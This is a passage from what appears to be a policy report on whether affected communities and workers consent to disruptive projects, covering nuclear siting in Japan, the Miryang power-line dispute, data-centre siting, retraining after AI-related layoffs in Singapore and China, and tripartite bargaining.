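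Japan's government mostly kept its promise to pay, and host towns kept cooperating for decades. But a town that could freely refuse its first reactor found it much harder to refuse its third, though nobody was threatening it. The grants also followed administrative boundaries, which did not match the area exposed to radiation in an accident. The village of Iitate hosted no reactor, but its people had to leave after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

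### The Maki referendum

Maki, a coastal town of 30,000 people in Niigata Prefecture, rejected a reactor that Tohoku Electric had been planning for about 25 years. Residents had forced out a mayor who supported the plant and elected Takaaki Sasaguchi, who promised them a vote. On 4 August 1996, in Japan's first local referendum on a nuclear plant, 12,478 voted against and 7,904 for, according to The Irish Times' *Town votes no to nuclear plant*. Turnout was 88 per cent, so opponents made up more than half of all eligible voters.

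The vote was not binding. Los Angeles Times' *In Historic Vote, Japanese Town Rejects Nuclear Plant* reports that officials and power company executives promised to work harder to "gain the people's understanding". The plant was never built because the town owned land in the middle of the site. Sasaguchi sold it to members of an anti-nuclear group without asking the town council, and supporters of the plant sued. CNIC's *Abandoned plans for Suzu and Maki Nuclear Power Plants* notes that voters re-elected him and that he won in every court. The Supreme Court ruled on 18 December 2003, and Tohoku Electric abandoned the project six days later. The Japan Times' *Public opposition dooms nuclear plant* reports that it was the first project in the government's power plan to be scrapped. If the company had already owned the land, the referendum might have achieved much less.

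In 2001 the chamber of commerce in Miyama, another small coastal town, submitted a petition for a nuclear plant that represented 64 per cent of residents, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *No thanks says Miyama*. About two-thirds of voters opposed the plant in the secret ballot that followed. Some people may have changed their minds during the campaign, but in a small town it is awkward to refuse a neighbour who comes to the door with a petition, especially one who is also a customer or an employer. This is the kind of hidden dissent that Kuran described.

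### How officials chose the sites

The American political scientist Daniel Aldrich studied where Japan put its nuclear plants, dams and airports. In *Site Fights*, he argues that authorities chose among technically suitable sites by looking for weaker civil society, meaning groups such as fishing cooperatives that could organise resistance. The towns offered these payments were therefore not a random selection. In a few cases a powerful politician wanted the project in his own district. Aldrich adds in a 2008 article that officials were less likely to complete a project where civil society was stronger.

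Aldrich inferred the officials' reasoning from the pattern of sites. Officials could defend their choices as avoiding places that didn't want the plants, but a place with few organisations may be just as opposed and less able to show it. If Aldrich is right, a host town's acceptance is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because officials picked the town partly because it was unable to refuse.

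### Miryang

South Korea's state power company, KEPCO, planned a 90.5-kilometre, 765,000-volt line with 161 towers to carry electricity from a new reactor on the south-east coast. Sixty-nine of the towers were to stand in Miryang, a farming area where many residents were elderly. Amnesty International (2013) reported villagers' complaints that a consultation in 2005 had left out those most affected. The government approved the project in 2007.

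KEPCO could take land without the owner's agreement. Amnesty International found that farmers received much less than the market value, and that people with land more than 30 metres from the towers were not eligible for compensation. These landowners suffered too, because nobody wanted to buy their land and many had borrowed against it. In 2013 KEPCO raised its offer to 18.5 billion won for the affected villages, including about 4 million won paid directly to each household.

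KEPCO claimed that 15 villages had agreed. Opponents denied this and said they wanted KEPCO to change the route and were not interested in money, according to Global Voices' *South Korean rural town fights against high voltage tower construction* (2013). Sohn Hee-kyong, a 78-year-old rice farmer whose husband's grave was near the line, had joined the protest camp. "My family has lived here for 500 years," she said in a press report archived by News Sniffer.

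Changing the route became more expensive as KEPCO built more of the line. By May 2013 it had built 109 of the towers, and only 52 remained (The Korea Times, 2013). The line was useless without the remaining towers, so KEPCO could say that the country had no alternative. This was true by then, but only because KEPCO had built the rest of the line before settling with the villagers in Miryang.

The company also asked a court to make 13 residents pay 1 million won for each day they delayed the work, according to CNIC. Two residents killed themselves during the dispute. Amnesty International's *South Korea* (2014) reports that about 2,000 police broke up a protest by some 300 people on 11 June 2014, and that 14 people were reported injured. KEPCO finished the towers that year. In 2019 the head of the national police apologised for how officers had treated the protesters. A decade after the raid,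 more than a hundred households were still refusing the money.

Compensation failed in Miryang by every part of this report's standard. People could not refuse safely, many did not cooperate, and much of the promised money never reached those who would not sign for it. KEPCO built its line, but other villages now cite Miryang when they threaten to resist.

### Power and water for Yongin

Villagers in Yeongam, in the far south-west, promised a "second Miryang" in October 2026. They oppose a transmission line that would help supply the chip factories planned at Yongin, south of Seoul. Samsung and SK hynix expect to need 15 gigawatts there (황 2026, *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*), roughly 15 per cent of the country's peak demand. The leader of the Yeongam campaign says that KEPCO and the authorities drew the route among themselves and that residents found out afterwards (손 2026,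 *없는 놈 삶터만 짓밟나*).

People who live on the site of Samsung's complex have to leave. President Lee wants the factories ready while demand for AI chips lasts, and the government has brought completion forward by seven years to 2040. The state housing corporation, LH, says that compensation for 99 per cent of the private land is complete or at the settlement stage. But only 43 per cent of landowners have accepted its offers (Ko 2026, *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*). The others have asked for a ruling on the price, which may bring them more money but can't let them keep the land.

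Kim Chun-sik, a resident who is suing to cancel the project, told 손 that LH pays 1.2 to 1.3 million won per *pyeong* (3.3 square metres) for farmland, while paddies in nearby villages now cost 2 to 3 million. Korean law excludes from compensation any rise in value that the project causes. This stops owners from profiting at the taxpayer's expense, but it also means a farmer can't buy an equivalent field nearby with what he receives. Kim also said LH was offering the 89 firms on the site priority for replacement plots in the order they agreed to leave. The plots were not ready, and a manager at one of the firms, a medical device maker, did not know when they would be ready or what they would cost.

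The project's water pipeline to Yongin has also met opposition. According to 이데일리, people in Gwangju, a city near Seoul (not the site of the 1980 uprising), rallied on 3 September against "one-sided sacrifice" because the pipeline will run through their city.

The government has learned from Miryang to offer communities more money. Under a plan of 15 September 2026, areas along major new lines will receive 2 billion won per kilometre, and about two-thirds will go to the nearest villages to build solar panels. In the ministry's 58-kilometre example, each household would earn about 3.85 million won (about $2,800) a year (김, 2026, *정부, 송전망 옆 주민에 연 385만원 ‘햇빛소득’ 지원*). That annual income is nearly as much as the one-time payment offered to Miryang's households. To address objections that money cannot, the ministry also plans to merge lines, which would avoid building up to 2,214 new towers, or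 47 per cent, and to bury some sections near homes.

The plan has not settled who decides. The ministry will hold extra briefings before the committees that choose routes are formed, but it will write to residents once a committee has picked a corridor, when someone else has already made the decision. *전력망 주민 수용성 '한전'보다 전문조직이 나서야* (최, 2026) reports that speakers at a parliamentary seminar in November argued that residents' trust in the procedure matters more than radiation readings, and that a neutral body should deal with residents instead of KEPCO.

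In Hanam, on the edge of Seoul, KEPCO wants to expand a substation at the end of a 4.6 trillion won line from the east coast. Fifteen rounds of talks with the city and residents had failed by November, and officials were considering using a special law on the power grid to go ahead anyway, according to 서울신문's *동해안~ 수도권 ‘4.6조원 전력길’ 마지막 관문서 막히나* (2026). Delay is a problem for them, because large lines and substations take about ten years on average, partly because of complaints and permits, as 이 (2026) reports in *민원·인허가에 막힌 송전망…72조 투입해도 건설엔 10년*. But residents who know the government may override them have less reason to believe the talks are about whether to build.

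Another option is to build factories closer to the electricity supply. In the summer the government announced four memory-chip plants in the south-west, worth 800 trillion won, but *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?* (김, 2026) found that the government's plans for power and water were still only outlines. The plants will also need their own power lines, though shorter ones.

### Data centres next to apartments

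Most people who live near a new data centre are offered no payment. In Doksan-dong, a district of south-western Seoul, a developer is building an eight-storey data centre about 100 metres from the entrance to a complex of more than 1,700 households. The Korea Times' *'Why not Gangnam?'* (2026) reports that by 21 September 2026 residents had protested outside the district office for 203 days in a row. Gangnam is Seoul's richest area, and a local councillor who lives in the complex suspects that developers chose Doksan-dong because land there is cheap. He also says the building will bring the district no tax revenue.

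The residents of Doksan-dong accept that the country needs data centres for AI, but they ask why this one has to be beside their homes and why nobody told them. The government measured electromagnetic fields at six other data centres and found levels of about 1 per cent of the safety limit, so the fear of electromagnetic fields looks unfounded. The measurements don't explain the choice of site or the lack of notice. In October, after members of parliament raised the local opposition, the government said it was preparing guidelines on coexistence with residents, which would also cover small data centres, according to 이데일리. Some American towns have voted on data centres, but Doksan-dong's residents have not been given a vote.

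Japan has had similar disputes. AsiaOne's *Japan's data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents* (2026) describes Susumu Goto's house in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, which used to overlook a field where neighbours played baseball. It now faces two data centres 31 metres tall, and tests of their backup generators emit black fumes at least once a month. In Inzai, residents have sued to cancel the permit for a 52.7-metre building on a site 11 metres from their flats. Global Times' *日本居民抗议“数据中心开到家门口”* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's digest of the Japanese press, quotes their lawyer blaming a gap in the law. Officials classify data centres as "other" buildings, which allows them in residential areas.

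Data centres pay property tax in Japan, and cities such as Inzai have gained from it. But the whole city shares the tax revenue, while the people on Goto's street breathe the fumes. The outvoted minority is now a street within a city rather than a small town within a country.

Taiwan has limited data centres to protect its power grid, even though its government wants an "AI island". In August 2024 the state utility, Taipower, said it would stop approving data centres above 5 megawatts north of Taoyuan, because the north uses more power than it generates. In May 2025 Foxconn's chairman said its planned 100-megawatt AI centre with Nvidia would be built in stages because electricity was scarce. Taipower's limit kept some data centres away from northern residents, but engineers set it, and it gave residents no right to object. It also encourages developers to look to the south, where residents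 did not choose the limit either.

### A fair share or a bribe

Offering people money to host a facility can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the authorities were considering a nuclear waste site. Without payment, 50.8 per cent said they would accept the site, but only 24.6 per cent did when offered a yearly payment. In a second survey of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The offers went as high as $8,700 a person, but the amount made no difference, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

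The economists' explanation is that people had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, and payment turned that duty into a sale at a price they didn't like. In *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard*, Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996) say that some people rejected the money as a bribe, but they also think compensation can eventually win a community's support.

Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition there, and that trust in the agency running the site mattered more. But in a randomised experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives could help to overcome local opposition. All the respondents were answering hypothetical questions, and the Swiss respondents were asked the same question twice,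 so some may have treated the second asking as a test of character.

The Swiss result also applies poorly to Miryang. Money can only displace public spirit that already exists, and people who learn of a power line after others have chosen its route have had little chance to volunteer. They had a simpler reason to distrust KEPCO's money, since taking it meant giving up their objection.

A payment looks more like a fair share than a bribe when a general rule sets the amount, it covers everyone harmed, and it also goes to people who opposed the project. Japan's grants met the first condition, but a town got them only if it agreed to the project. LH's priority for firms that agree early is closer to a bribe, because it rewards them for giving in before their neighbours do. South Korea's solar income could be either, depending on whether a village that keeps opposing its line still gets the panels.

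Timing matters at least as much. If a village hears of the 3.85 million won only after the route for the towers is set, the payment is a consolation rather than part of a bargain. Wolfenschiessen, the Swiss village chosen for the waste site, eventually voted to accept it on negotiated terms that included compensation, but voters in the surrounding canton rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002.

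## Retraining and the job at the end of it

A translator whose agency has switched to AI often can't keep her job, and her government is most likely to offer her a retraining course. During a debate on AI in May 2026, a Singaporean minister said that the government "cannot protect every job" but would do its best "to support and protect every worker", as Mothership (2026) reported. That promise is too vague to check, but researchers can measure whether people who retrain find work, and at what pay.

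### Three things called retraining

Ministers use "retraining" for three different offers. One is a general course that anyone may take, such as evening classes in data analysis. Nobody knows which jobs AI will leave unaffected, so it makes sense to let people choose skills they can carry from one employer to the next. Employers underinvest in such skills because a rival may hire away the person they trained. The drawback is that the trainee spends months on skills she can only guess will be useful, and no employer has promised her a job.

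Alternatively, the state can tie the course to a vacancy. An employer hires someone who lacks the skills and trains her on the job, and the government reimburses part of her wages. The employer's willingness to hire is good evidence that somebody wants the skill. But the company might have hired her without the subsidy, or she may have got the job at the expense of another applicant.

An employer can also redesign a worker's job. A bank that automates letters might train its clerks to handle complaints, so they never lose a month's pay and the bank keeps people who know its customers. But the bank decides how many redesigned jobs there will be, and it could easily replace 50 old jobs with 30 new ones.

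To find out whether retraining works, we need to compare trained people with similar people who were not trained. Singapore's cash payments to jobseekers show how misleading a simple success rate can be. Lianhe Zaobao's *求职援助计划惠及5700人 逾六成半年内找到新工作* (2026) reports that 66.5 per cent of recipients found work within six months of joining the scheme, while the latest figure for all laid-off residents is 54.9 per cent. The difference does not show that the scheme works, because recipients must meet an income limit and their six months are counted from when they join, not from when they lose their jobs. The manpower ministry thinks it is too early to judge the scheme, and is now comparing recipients with similar people who did not receive the payments.

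### A tax on cheap labour

Singapore's first big skills policy targeted employers. By the late 1970s the country was short of workers, but factories were still hiring people at low wages to sew and solder, and ministers expected poorer neighbours to take that work eventually. From 1979 the government used the National Wages Council, a body of officials, employers and unions, to push wages up steeply for three years. In October 1979 it also began charging employers a levy on the pay of anyone who earned less than about S$750 a month. The levy began at 2 per cent and soon rose to 4.

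The money went into the Skills Development Fund, and employers could get it back mainly by training their staff. A plant with 200 assemblers on S$500 a month would have paid S$4,000 a month if it left their jobs as they were. From 1983 the government also ran classes in basic English and arithmetic, because about half the workforce had not gone beyond primary school.

For several years pay rose quickly, unemployment stayed low, and people who left a closing garment factory could usually find work at an electronics plant. It is hard to say how much the training contributed, since the economy was growing by 8 per cent or more in most years and nobody compared trainees with similar untrained workers. In 1985 the economy shrank, and the high-wage policy ended at about the same time. A government committee concluded that labour costs had risen faster than productivity, and in 1986 the government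 cut employers' contributions to workers' compulsory savings from 25 to 10 per cent of pay and cut the levy to 1 per cent.

### What a general course is worth

SkillsFuture, which the government launched in 2015, let individuals choose their own courses. Every citizen aged 25 or over received S$500 to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 those aged 40 and above received another S$4,000. In 2017 a criminal syndicate defrauded the skills agency of nearly S$40 million by claiming for training that never happened.

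The best official study of general courses, *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training*, covers people who trained between 2011 and 2014, before SkillsFuture. It appeared in the government's economic survey for 2018. WSQ is a national system of short modules that can add up to a full qualification. Motivated people are more likely both to take courses and to get pay rises, so a comparison with people who never trained would overstate the benefit of the courses. The study instead compares trainees with people who took the same sort of training two years later, looking at both groups in the year between. It also matches the two groups on age, education, industry and earlier pay.

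People who completed a short module earned 0.8 per cent more than the comparison group a year later, or about S$24 a month on a wage of S$3,000. Those with a full qualification earned 5.8 per cent more. Among people who were out of work when they trained, those who completed a module were 3.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have a job the next year, and those with a full qualification were 2.6 points more likely. The economists estimated that the training moved about 6,500 people into work over four years. Over the same period, 190,000 to 270,000 people a year earned at least one certificate, though most of them already had jobs.

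Even these modest estimates may be too high. The study uses data on the comparison group from the year before they signed up for a course, and people often sign up because work has been going badly. Jobless people who quickly found work also had less reason to enrol later. Both patterns would make the comparison group look worse than a representative sample of untrained people.

More recently, the Institute for Adult Learning (2025), a Singaporean research and training body, found that structured training alone brings no significant wage return, and that its effect depends on people's education and the skills their jobs require. This is discouraging for a laid-off clerk, who has no job in which to use what she learns. The WSQ article also summarises a review by David Card and colleagues of more than 200 evaluations from many countries. Training for the unemployed had little effect in the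 first year and more after two or three, but Singapore's payments to jobseekers stop after six months.

### Hiring first

The government has better results to report from courses tied to a vacancy. Under its Career Conversion Programme, an employer hires a jobseeker and trains her for between three months and two years. The government reimburses up to 70 per cent of her salary, or up to 90 per cent if she is 40 or older or has been unemployed for a long time. Zhang and Ng (2024), in *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme*, followed more than 17,900 people who joined between 2017 and 2022. They matched each group of joiners to people with similar ages, employers and work histories, and compared how their pay changed over time.

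Participants' wages were 2.5 per cent higher than the comparison group's in the first year and about 6 per cent higher in each of the next four. People aged 40 and over gained 8.8 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for younger participants. This is encouraging because employers least want to retrain older workers.

In *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026), the manpower ministry told Parliament that about nine in ten participants had stayed employed for at least two years. Zhang and Ng report almost the same rate, 90.3 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for similar people who had changed jobs without the programme. The programme may therefore account for 3.7 percentage points.

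Even that comparison leaves out the hardest step, getting hired, because everyone in it already had a new job. Zhang and Ng also excluded participants who had spent less than three months with the employer. The study therefore shows that the programme is good for people whom an employer hires, but not how many laid-off people no employer would hire. The programme is also small, with about 3,000 participants a year, and is open to people who were never laid off.

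People who train before they have a job offer do less well. About half of those who finish the SkillsFuture Career Transition Programme, which trains people first, find work within six months, according to the same parliamentary answer. That is no better than the rate for laid-off residents in general, though the trainees may already have been harder to place.

### Layoffs and new jobs in 2026

Employers in Singapore laid off 4,800 people in the third quarter of 2026, the most since late 2020 (Lim, 2026, *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026*). That is two in every thousand employees, which is far from a crisis. Total employment grew by 27,700 in the same quarter, but most of the growth was among non-residents, in industries such as construction and manufacturing. Jobs for residents grew mainly in essential and public services, so the overall growth is little comfort to a bank analyst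 who has just lost her job.

Singapore's statisticians group professionals, managers, executives and technicians as PMETs. In November the acting manpower minister, Jasmin Lau, compared the position of PMETs and of all laid-off workers with a decade ago. The figures are in Ng Wei Kai (2026), *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts*.

| | Ten years ago | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
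| PMETs' share of the workforce | about 60% | about 60% |
| PMETs' share of those laid off | 60 to 70% | about 90% |
| Laid-off workers in a new job within six months | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| Within a year | 77.9% | 69.8% |

The fall in re-employment is probably real but a little smaller than the table suggests. The 54.9 per cent is for the second quarter of 2026, and Human Resources Online (2026) gives 55.4, 57.4 and 60.7 per cent for the three quarters before it. The ministry's director of statistics warned in 2025 that quarterly rates swing because some groups of laid-off workers are easier to employ than others, according to a Straits Times story on Magzter (2025). All four rates are still below the level of ten years ago, by an average of seven or eight points. In May the ministry still described the time people took to find new jobs as broadly stable, at 2.6 months (*Written Answer to PQ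 on Re-entry for retrenched workers*, 2026), but that average presumably leaves out people who have not found one.

Lau attributes most of the layoffs to tariffs and the conflict in the Middle East. She thinks AI has not yet begun to displace workers, although some firms are hiring more slowly while they try it out. Ng Chee Meng, the head of the NTUC and also a minister, was less definite in October, saying that restructuring because of AI could be one of many causes (Ng Wei Kai, *New structural gaps are appearing in the workforce*, 2026). Neither can cite a count of layoffs caused by AI. The ministry has told Parliament that AI is difficult to isolate as a cause because companies usually automate as part of a wider reorganisation (*Written Answer to PQ on AI-related Retrenchments*, 2026), and reorganisation is the reason employers most often give for layoffs.

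Lau may well be right, since the industries laying people off also sell to the rest of the world. But there are some signs that AI is contributing. CNA's *Fresh grads taking longer to secure jobs* (2026) reports that re-employment fell most among clerical, sales and service workers, graduates and people under 30, roughly the people one would expect AI to affect early. The cause matters less to laid-off workers, who need the same help either way, than it does to the minister. But it matters a great deal for consent, because if officials can't tell which job losses AI caused, the public can't check the claim that it caused hardly any.

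The new jobs often pay less. According to Lianhe Zaobao, of the PMETs who were laid off between 2023 and 2025 and found work again, about two-thirds changed industry, and more than 60 per cent of those who changed took a pay cut. So at least four in ten of those who found work earned less than before. People who stayed in their industry were less likely to lose pay, which is a problem for a policy that encourages workers to move into new fields.

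Older professionals do worst, and most of them don't qualify for the cash payments. About 4,200 PMETs aged 45 to 59 lost their jobs in 2025, a thousand more than in 2024, and fewer than half had found another within six months. Only about a fifth of those laid off in 2023 and 2024 would have qualified for jobseeker support, according to *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59* (2026). The ministry says the scheme is meant for people on lower and middle incomes, which was a sensible rule when most people who needed help were low-paid. The ministry turned down 60 per cent of applicants in the scheme's first five months, according to The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme* (2025).

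Lau is considering wider eligibility and larger payments for people on middle incomes. She also wants ways to make companies pay severance when they can afford it, such as restricting their access to foreign workers or grants. But she mentioned that most employers who hire people from another sector now want them to retrain first. If that continues, the training with the best evidence behind it will become harder to get, and more people will have to take a course in their own time, hoping it leads to a job.

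### China's re-employment centres

China made a similar offer to far more people. Workers in state industry had what they called an iron rice bowl, a job for life that usually came with housing, a clinic and a pension. By the mid-1990s many of their employers were losing money, and by official count state firms laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003. Officials at first called them *xiagang*, or "off their posts", rather than unemployed, meaning they had no work but stayed on the company's books.

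In June 1998 the party leadership and the State Council ordered state firms with laid-off workers to open re-employment service centres. For up to three years a centre would pay the workers a living allowance, keep up their pension and medical contributions, train them and find them job openings. Anyone still without work after that would lose their last tie to the firm and move to unemployment insurance for at most two years, then to poverty relief. Workers had to sign an agreement to enter a centre, and some refused because they understood that signing began the three-year limit.

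This promise was much more definite than Singapore's, with named beneficiaries, a list of payments and a time limit. But the firm was generally supposed to pay a third of the cost, with the government and the unemployment insurance funds paying the rest. The firms that had laid off the most people were often insolvent, and the cities that had depended on their taxes were not much better off, so the centres had the least money where people needed them most.

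The labour ministry planned to train ten million laid-off workers in three years, and reported that it had beaten the target. But the official re-employment rate fell from about 50 per cent in 1998 to 42 per cent in 1999 and 30 per cent in 2001. These rates probably miss many people who sold vegetables or cleaned offices without reporting it, since they would have lost their allowance. The economists John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai found better evidence in a survey of five large cities at the end of 2001. Unemployment had reached double figures in all five. Few of those who had lost jobs received public help, and most were living on help from relatives.

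Few researchers tested whether the training worked. Benu Bidani and colleagues compared laid-off workers in two cities who had taken courses with similar workers who had not. Training helped people find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang, the capital of the north-eastern province of Liaoning. The most likely explanation is that so much of the north-east's heavy industry was failing at once. China's economy grew by 7 or 8 per cent a year in this period, but a furnace worker in Liaoning could not easily move to the coast, where factories preferred young migrants anyway. Most of Japan's displaced miners, by contrast, had looked for work during a boom.

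### Liaoyang and Daqing

The first entrants reached the three-year limit in 2001, and Liaoning began to close its centres that year as a trial for the rest of the country. In March 2002 thousands of workers marched in Liaoyang, an industrial city in the province. Many came from a ferro-alloy plant that had gone bankrupt owing them wages, pensions and severance pay, and they accused its managers of stealing what was left. Workers from several other factories joined them. The marchers were also furious with the chairman of the city's legislature, who had reportedly said in Beijing that Liaoyang had no unemployed people.

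The police arrested the leaders. A court sentenced two of them, Yao Fuxin and Xiao Yunliang, to seven and four years in prison for subversion. The authorities also paid some of the arrears and jailed the plant's former manager, so they evidently thought some of the workers' complaints were justified.

Protests at the Daqing oilfield, further north, had begun a few days earlier and were larger, with up to 50,000 people at their height by some reports. Daqing had been Mao's model for Chinese industry. Its protesters had given up their jobs for a lump sum based on years of service, without ever relying on a re-employment centre. They protested when the company raised the pension contributions they had to pay and ended their heating allowance. Many now thought that managers had misled them into signing the severance agreements.

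Bad retraining does not fully explain these protests. The protesters were not demanding better courses, and many other cities closed their centres without unrest on this scale. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who interviewed workers in Liaoning for *Against the Law* (2007), found that they appealed to the socialist state's promise of a livelihood in return for decades of low-paid work. The government had offered them training in place of that promise, and most had gone along with it while the allowance lasted. When no job came, they demanded the livelihood they had originally been promised, but the company that had made the promise was bankrupt.

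In China, retraining mostly postponed the dispute. This helped the government, because it spread millions of dismissals over several years and kept people tied to separate firms, where they were less likely to act together. But workers who went along with the scheme for three years because it paid an allowance and they had no alternative acquiesced rather than consented. Those who later resisted were punished.

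### Before the layoff

Singapore has seen no protests like those in Liaoyang, but its workers have lost much less, and their government never promised them lifelong work. Still, nothing in the evaluations suggests that courses make people agree to lose their jobs. Training that leads to a decent job does seem to reconcile people to the change afterwards, as it did for many Japanese miners. But a worker who first hears of her employer's plans when she is offered a course has had no chance to consent to them.

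Redesigning jobs is different because it can start while the worker still has some bargaining power, and it seems to be common. In the manpower ministry's survey for *Labour Market First Quarter 2026*, 18.9 per cent of firms had redesigned jobs because of AI, and 6.2 per cent had cut staff or hiring. The ministry takes this as a sign that AI is changing work more than it is destroying it. That may be true, but the survey counts firms rather than jobs and relies on employers' answers. A company that merges three jobs into two as people leave could truthfully report that it had redesigned jobs.

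Lau told a meeting of employers on 30 October that two companies in the same industry might buy the same AI, and one would have its staff develop new ways of working while the other cut its headcount. Lianhe Zaobao's *刘洁敏: AI取代多少工作难预测 劳资政须携手应对冲击* (2026) also describes Eligo, a small supplier of industrial parts, which plans to keep its employees and use AI to improve their skills. The government pays part of the cost of such projects. These examples are at odds with the claim that technology determines what happens to workers, and they raise the question of why a company that cuts jobs should receive the same treatment as one that develops new ways of working with its staff.

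Nobody seems to have evaluated job redesign the way Zhang and Ng evaluated hiring subsidies. A study would have to follow everyone employed at companies that redesigned jobs around AI, and at similar companies that bought the same tools without redesigning jobs, and compare who still had work two years later and what it paid. The ministry would first need to record which companies had adopted what, and it is still working out how to identify AI in its layoff statistics.

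Workers' say in the matter is also limited. Some companies have training committees in which managers and union representatives plan the training and job changes together. The management scholar Trevor Yu argued in *Workers shouldn’t have to figure out AI on their own* (2026) that the transition means redesigning work job by job, and the people who do the jobs presumably know most about them. But Singapore's labour law has also excluded the allocation of duties from collective bargaining since 1968, so a company can reject a union's suggestions and go ahead with its own redesign.

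## Bargaining between government, employers and unions

Singapore's unions sit with ministers and employers on the council that recommends how much pay should rise, but a company can reject what a union says about redesigning jobs. Governments usually create standing councils of this kind, called tripartite bodies, when they need something only workers can give, such as a pay freeze or an end to strikes. Workers can get a seat before parliament has voted on a change and before most payments or training courses arrive, so they might use it to agree to the terms. How far they can do so depends on what the seat allows them to do and whether the person who holds it can speak for them.

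### What a seat allows

Many in South Korea's ruling party want to let chip companies keep research engineers at work beyond the legal limit of 52 hours a week. A government that wants this could give the unions any of four levels of say. The right-hand column lists what Park Sang-man, head of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, wants on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers for shutting workers out*.

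| Level of say | What it means for the 52-hour plan | The metalworkers' demand on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The ministry tells the unions what it intends to do | Advance notice of new systems |
| Consultation | The ministry asks for objections and may ignore them | Joint assessment of the effects on jobs and conditions |
| Joint decision | The plan waits until both sides agree or an arbitrator decides | Union consent to important systems |
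| Veto | The unions can stop the plan for good | A legal right to block important systems |

Park treats consent and a veto as interchangeable demands, but they work differently. A German employer needs its works council's consent to introduce software that monitors staff. If they cannot agree, a board with a neutral chair settles the matter and the company can move on. A veto provides no way to resolve a deadlock, which is why it alarms governments that want to act quickly.

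Like most of Japan's factory committees, tripartite bodies are mainly consultative, because parliament still makes the law. South Korea's Economic, Social and Labor Council can adopt a decision by a two-thirds vote. A union federation could therefore oppose a proposal there and be outvoted, and ministers could then say that labour took part.

### Singapore's National Wages Council

By 1972 Singapore had nearly full employment, and the government feared that employers competing for workers would push up wages faster than investors would accept. It created the National Wages Council, with equal numbers of members from government, employers and unions. The economist Lim Chong Yah chaired it until 2001. The council meets in private each year and publishes only what all three sides have agreed. Its first recommendation was a wage rise of 8 per cent. The guidelines have no legal force, but in the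 1970s most employers followed them, partly because the government did so for its own staff.

The council has moved wages in whichever direction the government's strategy required. It held them back for most of the 1970s, pushed them up from 1979, and called for restraint after the recession of 1985. The NTUC, the national union federation, also accepted the cut in employers' contributions to workers' savings in 1986. By 1994 the employers' rate had risen back to 20 per cent of pay, compared with 25 per cent before the cut. Members had not been told when the rate would be restored, and they waited eight years to recover most of what they gave up.

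Voluntary guidelines helped the lowest-paid workers less. In 2012 the council recommended a rise of at least S$50 a month for people earning up to S$1,000, and only about three in ten firms with such workers complied in the first year. The government then turned to compulsory pay scales for particular trades, which committees of officials, employers and unions negotiate. A cleaner's minimum basic pay rose from S$1,000 a month in 2014 to S$1,570 in 2023. The NTUC had campaigned for these scales, and a few thousand cleaners probably could not have won as much by striking.

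### Whether an allied union can consent

In January 1986, workers at the oilfield-equipment maker Hydril wanted to strike. Ong Teng Cheong, who was both head of the NTUC and a cabinet minister, approved the strike. Years later he told the magazine *Asiaweek* that he hadn't told the cabinet because his colleagues would probably have stopped him. The strike lasted two days and the company settled. The NTUC could therefore act independently of the government at least once, but its leader had to hide this from the cabinet.

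The government has also limited what members can do when they dislike a deal. In 2003, after the SARS outbreak had sharply reduced passenger numbers, Singapore Airlines cut pay, and the leaders of the pilots' union accepted the cuts. In November the pilots voted out the union's whole committee. The next year Parliament amended the Trade Unions Act so that union officers could sign an agreement without a vote of the members, even if the union's rules required one. Employers can therefore rely more on an agreement that union leaders have signed, but the signature is weaker evidence that the members agreed.

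David Beetham would count the many agreements the NTUC has signed as consent, but they don't meet this report's stricter definition, because Singaporean workers can't vote a settlement down and rarely strike, and the NTUC would embarrass its own ministers by opposing them. It has more than a million members, but this doesn't prove consent either, since people also join for benefits such as discounts at its supermarkets.

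Defenders of the arrangement would answer that a union allied with the government hears about plans early, when they are still easy to change, and gets more than an opposing union would. The cleaners' pay supports this claim. But this is an argument that the system serves workers well (government "for the people", in Scharpf's terms), which it could do without their consent.

Ministers want to deal with AI through the same partnership. In October, Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, urged government, employers and unions to face its effects together. A good test of the NTUC's influence would be whether the government changes an AI measure after the federation publicly rejects it.

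### South Korea's pact of February 1998

South Korean unions entered their first big tripartite negotiation as opponents of the state. In December 1996 the ruling party passed a law making layoffs easier, in a dawn session without the opposition, and weeks of strikes forced it to back down. A revised law in March 1997 postponed the layoff rules for two years. But by the end of 1997 the country was close to default, and the International Monetary Fund and foreign creditors wanted companies to be able to lay off workers immediately.

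Kim Dae-jung, who had just won the presidency, brought the two union federations, the employers and the government together in mid-January 1998. They reached an agreement of some 90 items on 6 February, and the main items had very different outcomes.

| What the pact promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies could dismiss workers for urgent business reasons, including a takeover | Parliament passed the law on 14 February 1998 |
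| Agencies could supply temporary workers | Law passed the same month, in force from July 1998 |
| Better protection for the unemployed | Unemployment insurance reached the smallest workplaces in October 1998 |
| Teachers could form legal unions | From July 1999 |
| Civil servants could organise | Workplace councils from 1999, unions only from 2006 |
| Unions could take part in politics | Legal from 1998; a party the KCTU backed won ten seats in 2004 |
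| Unemployed people could join unions | The Supreme Court allowed it for some unions in 2004; parliament changed the law for company unions only from 2021 |

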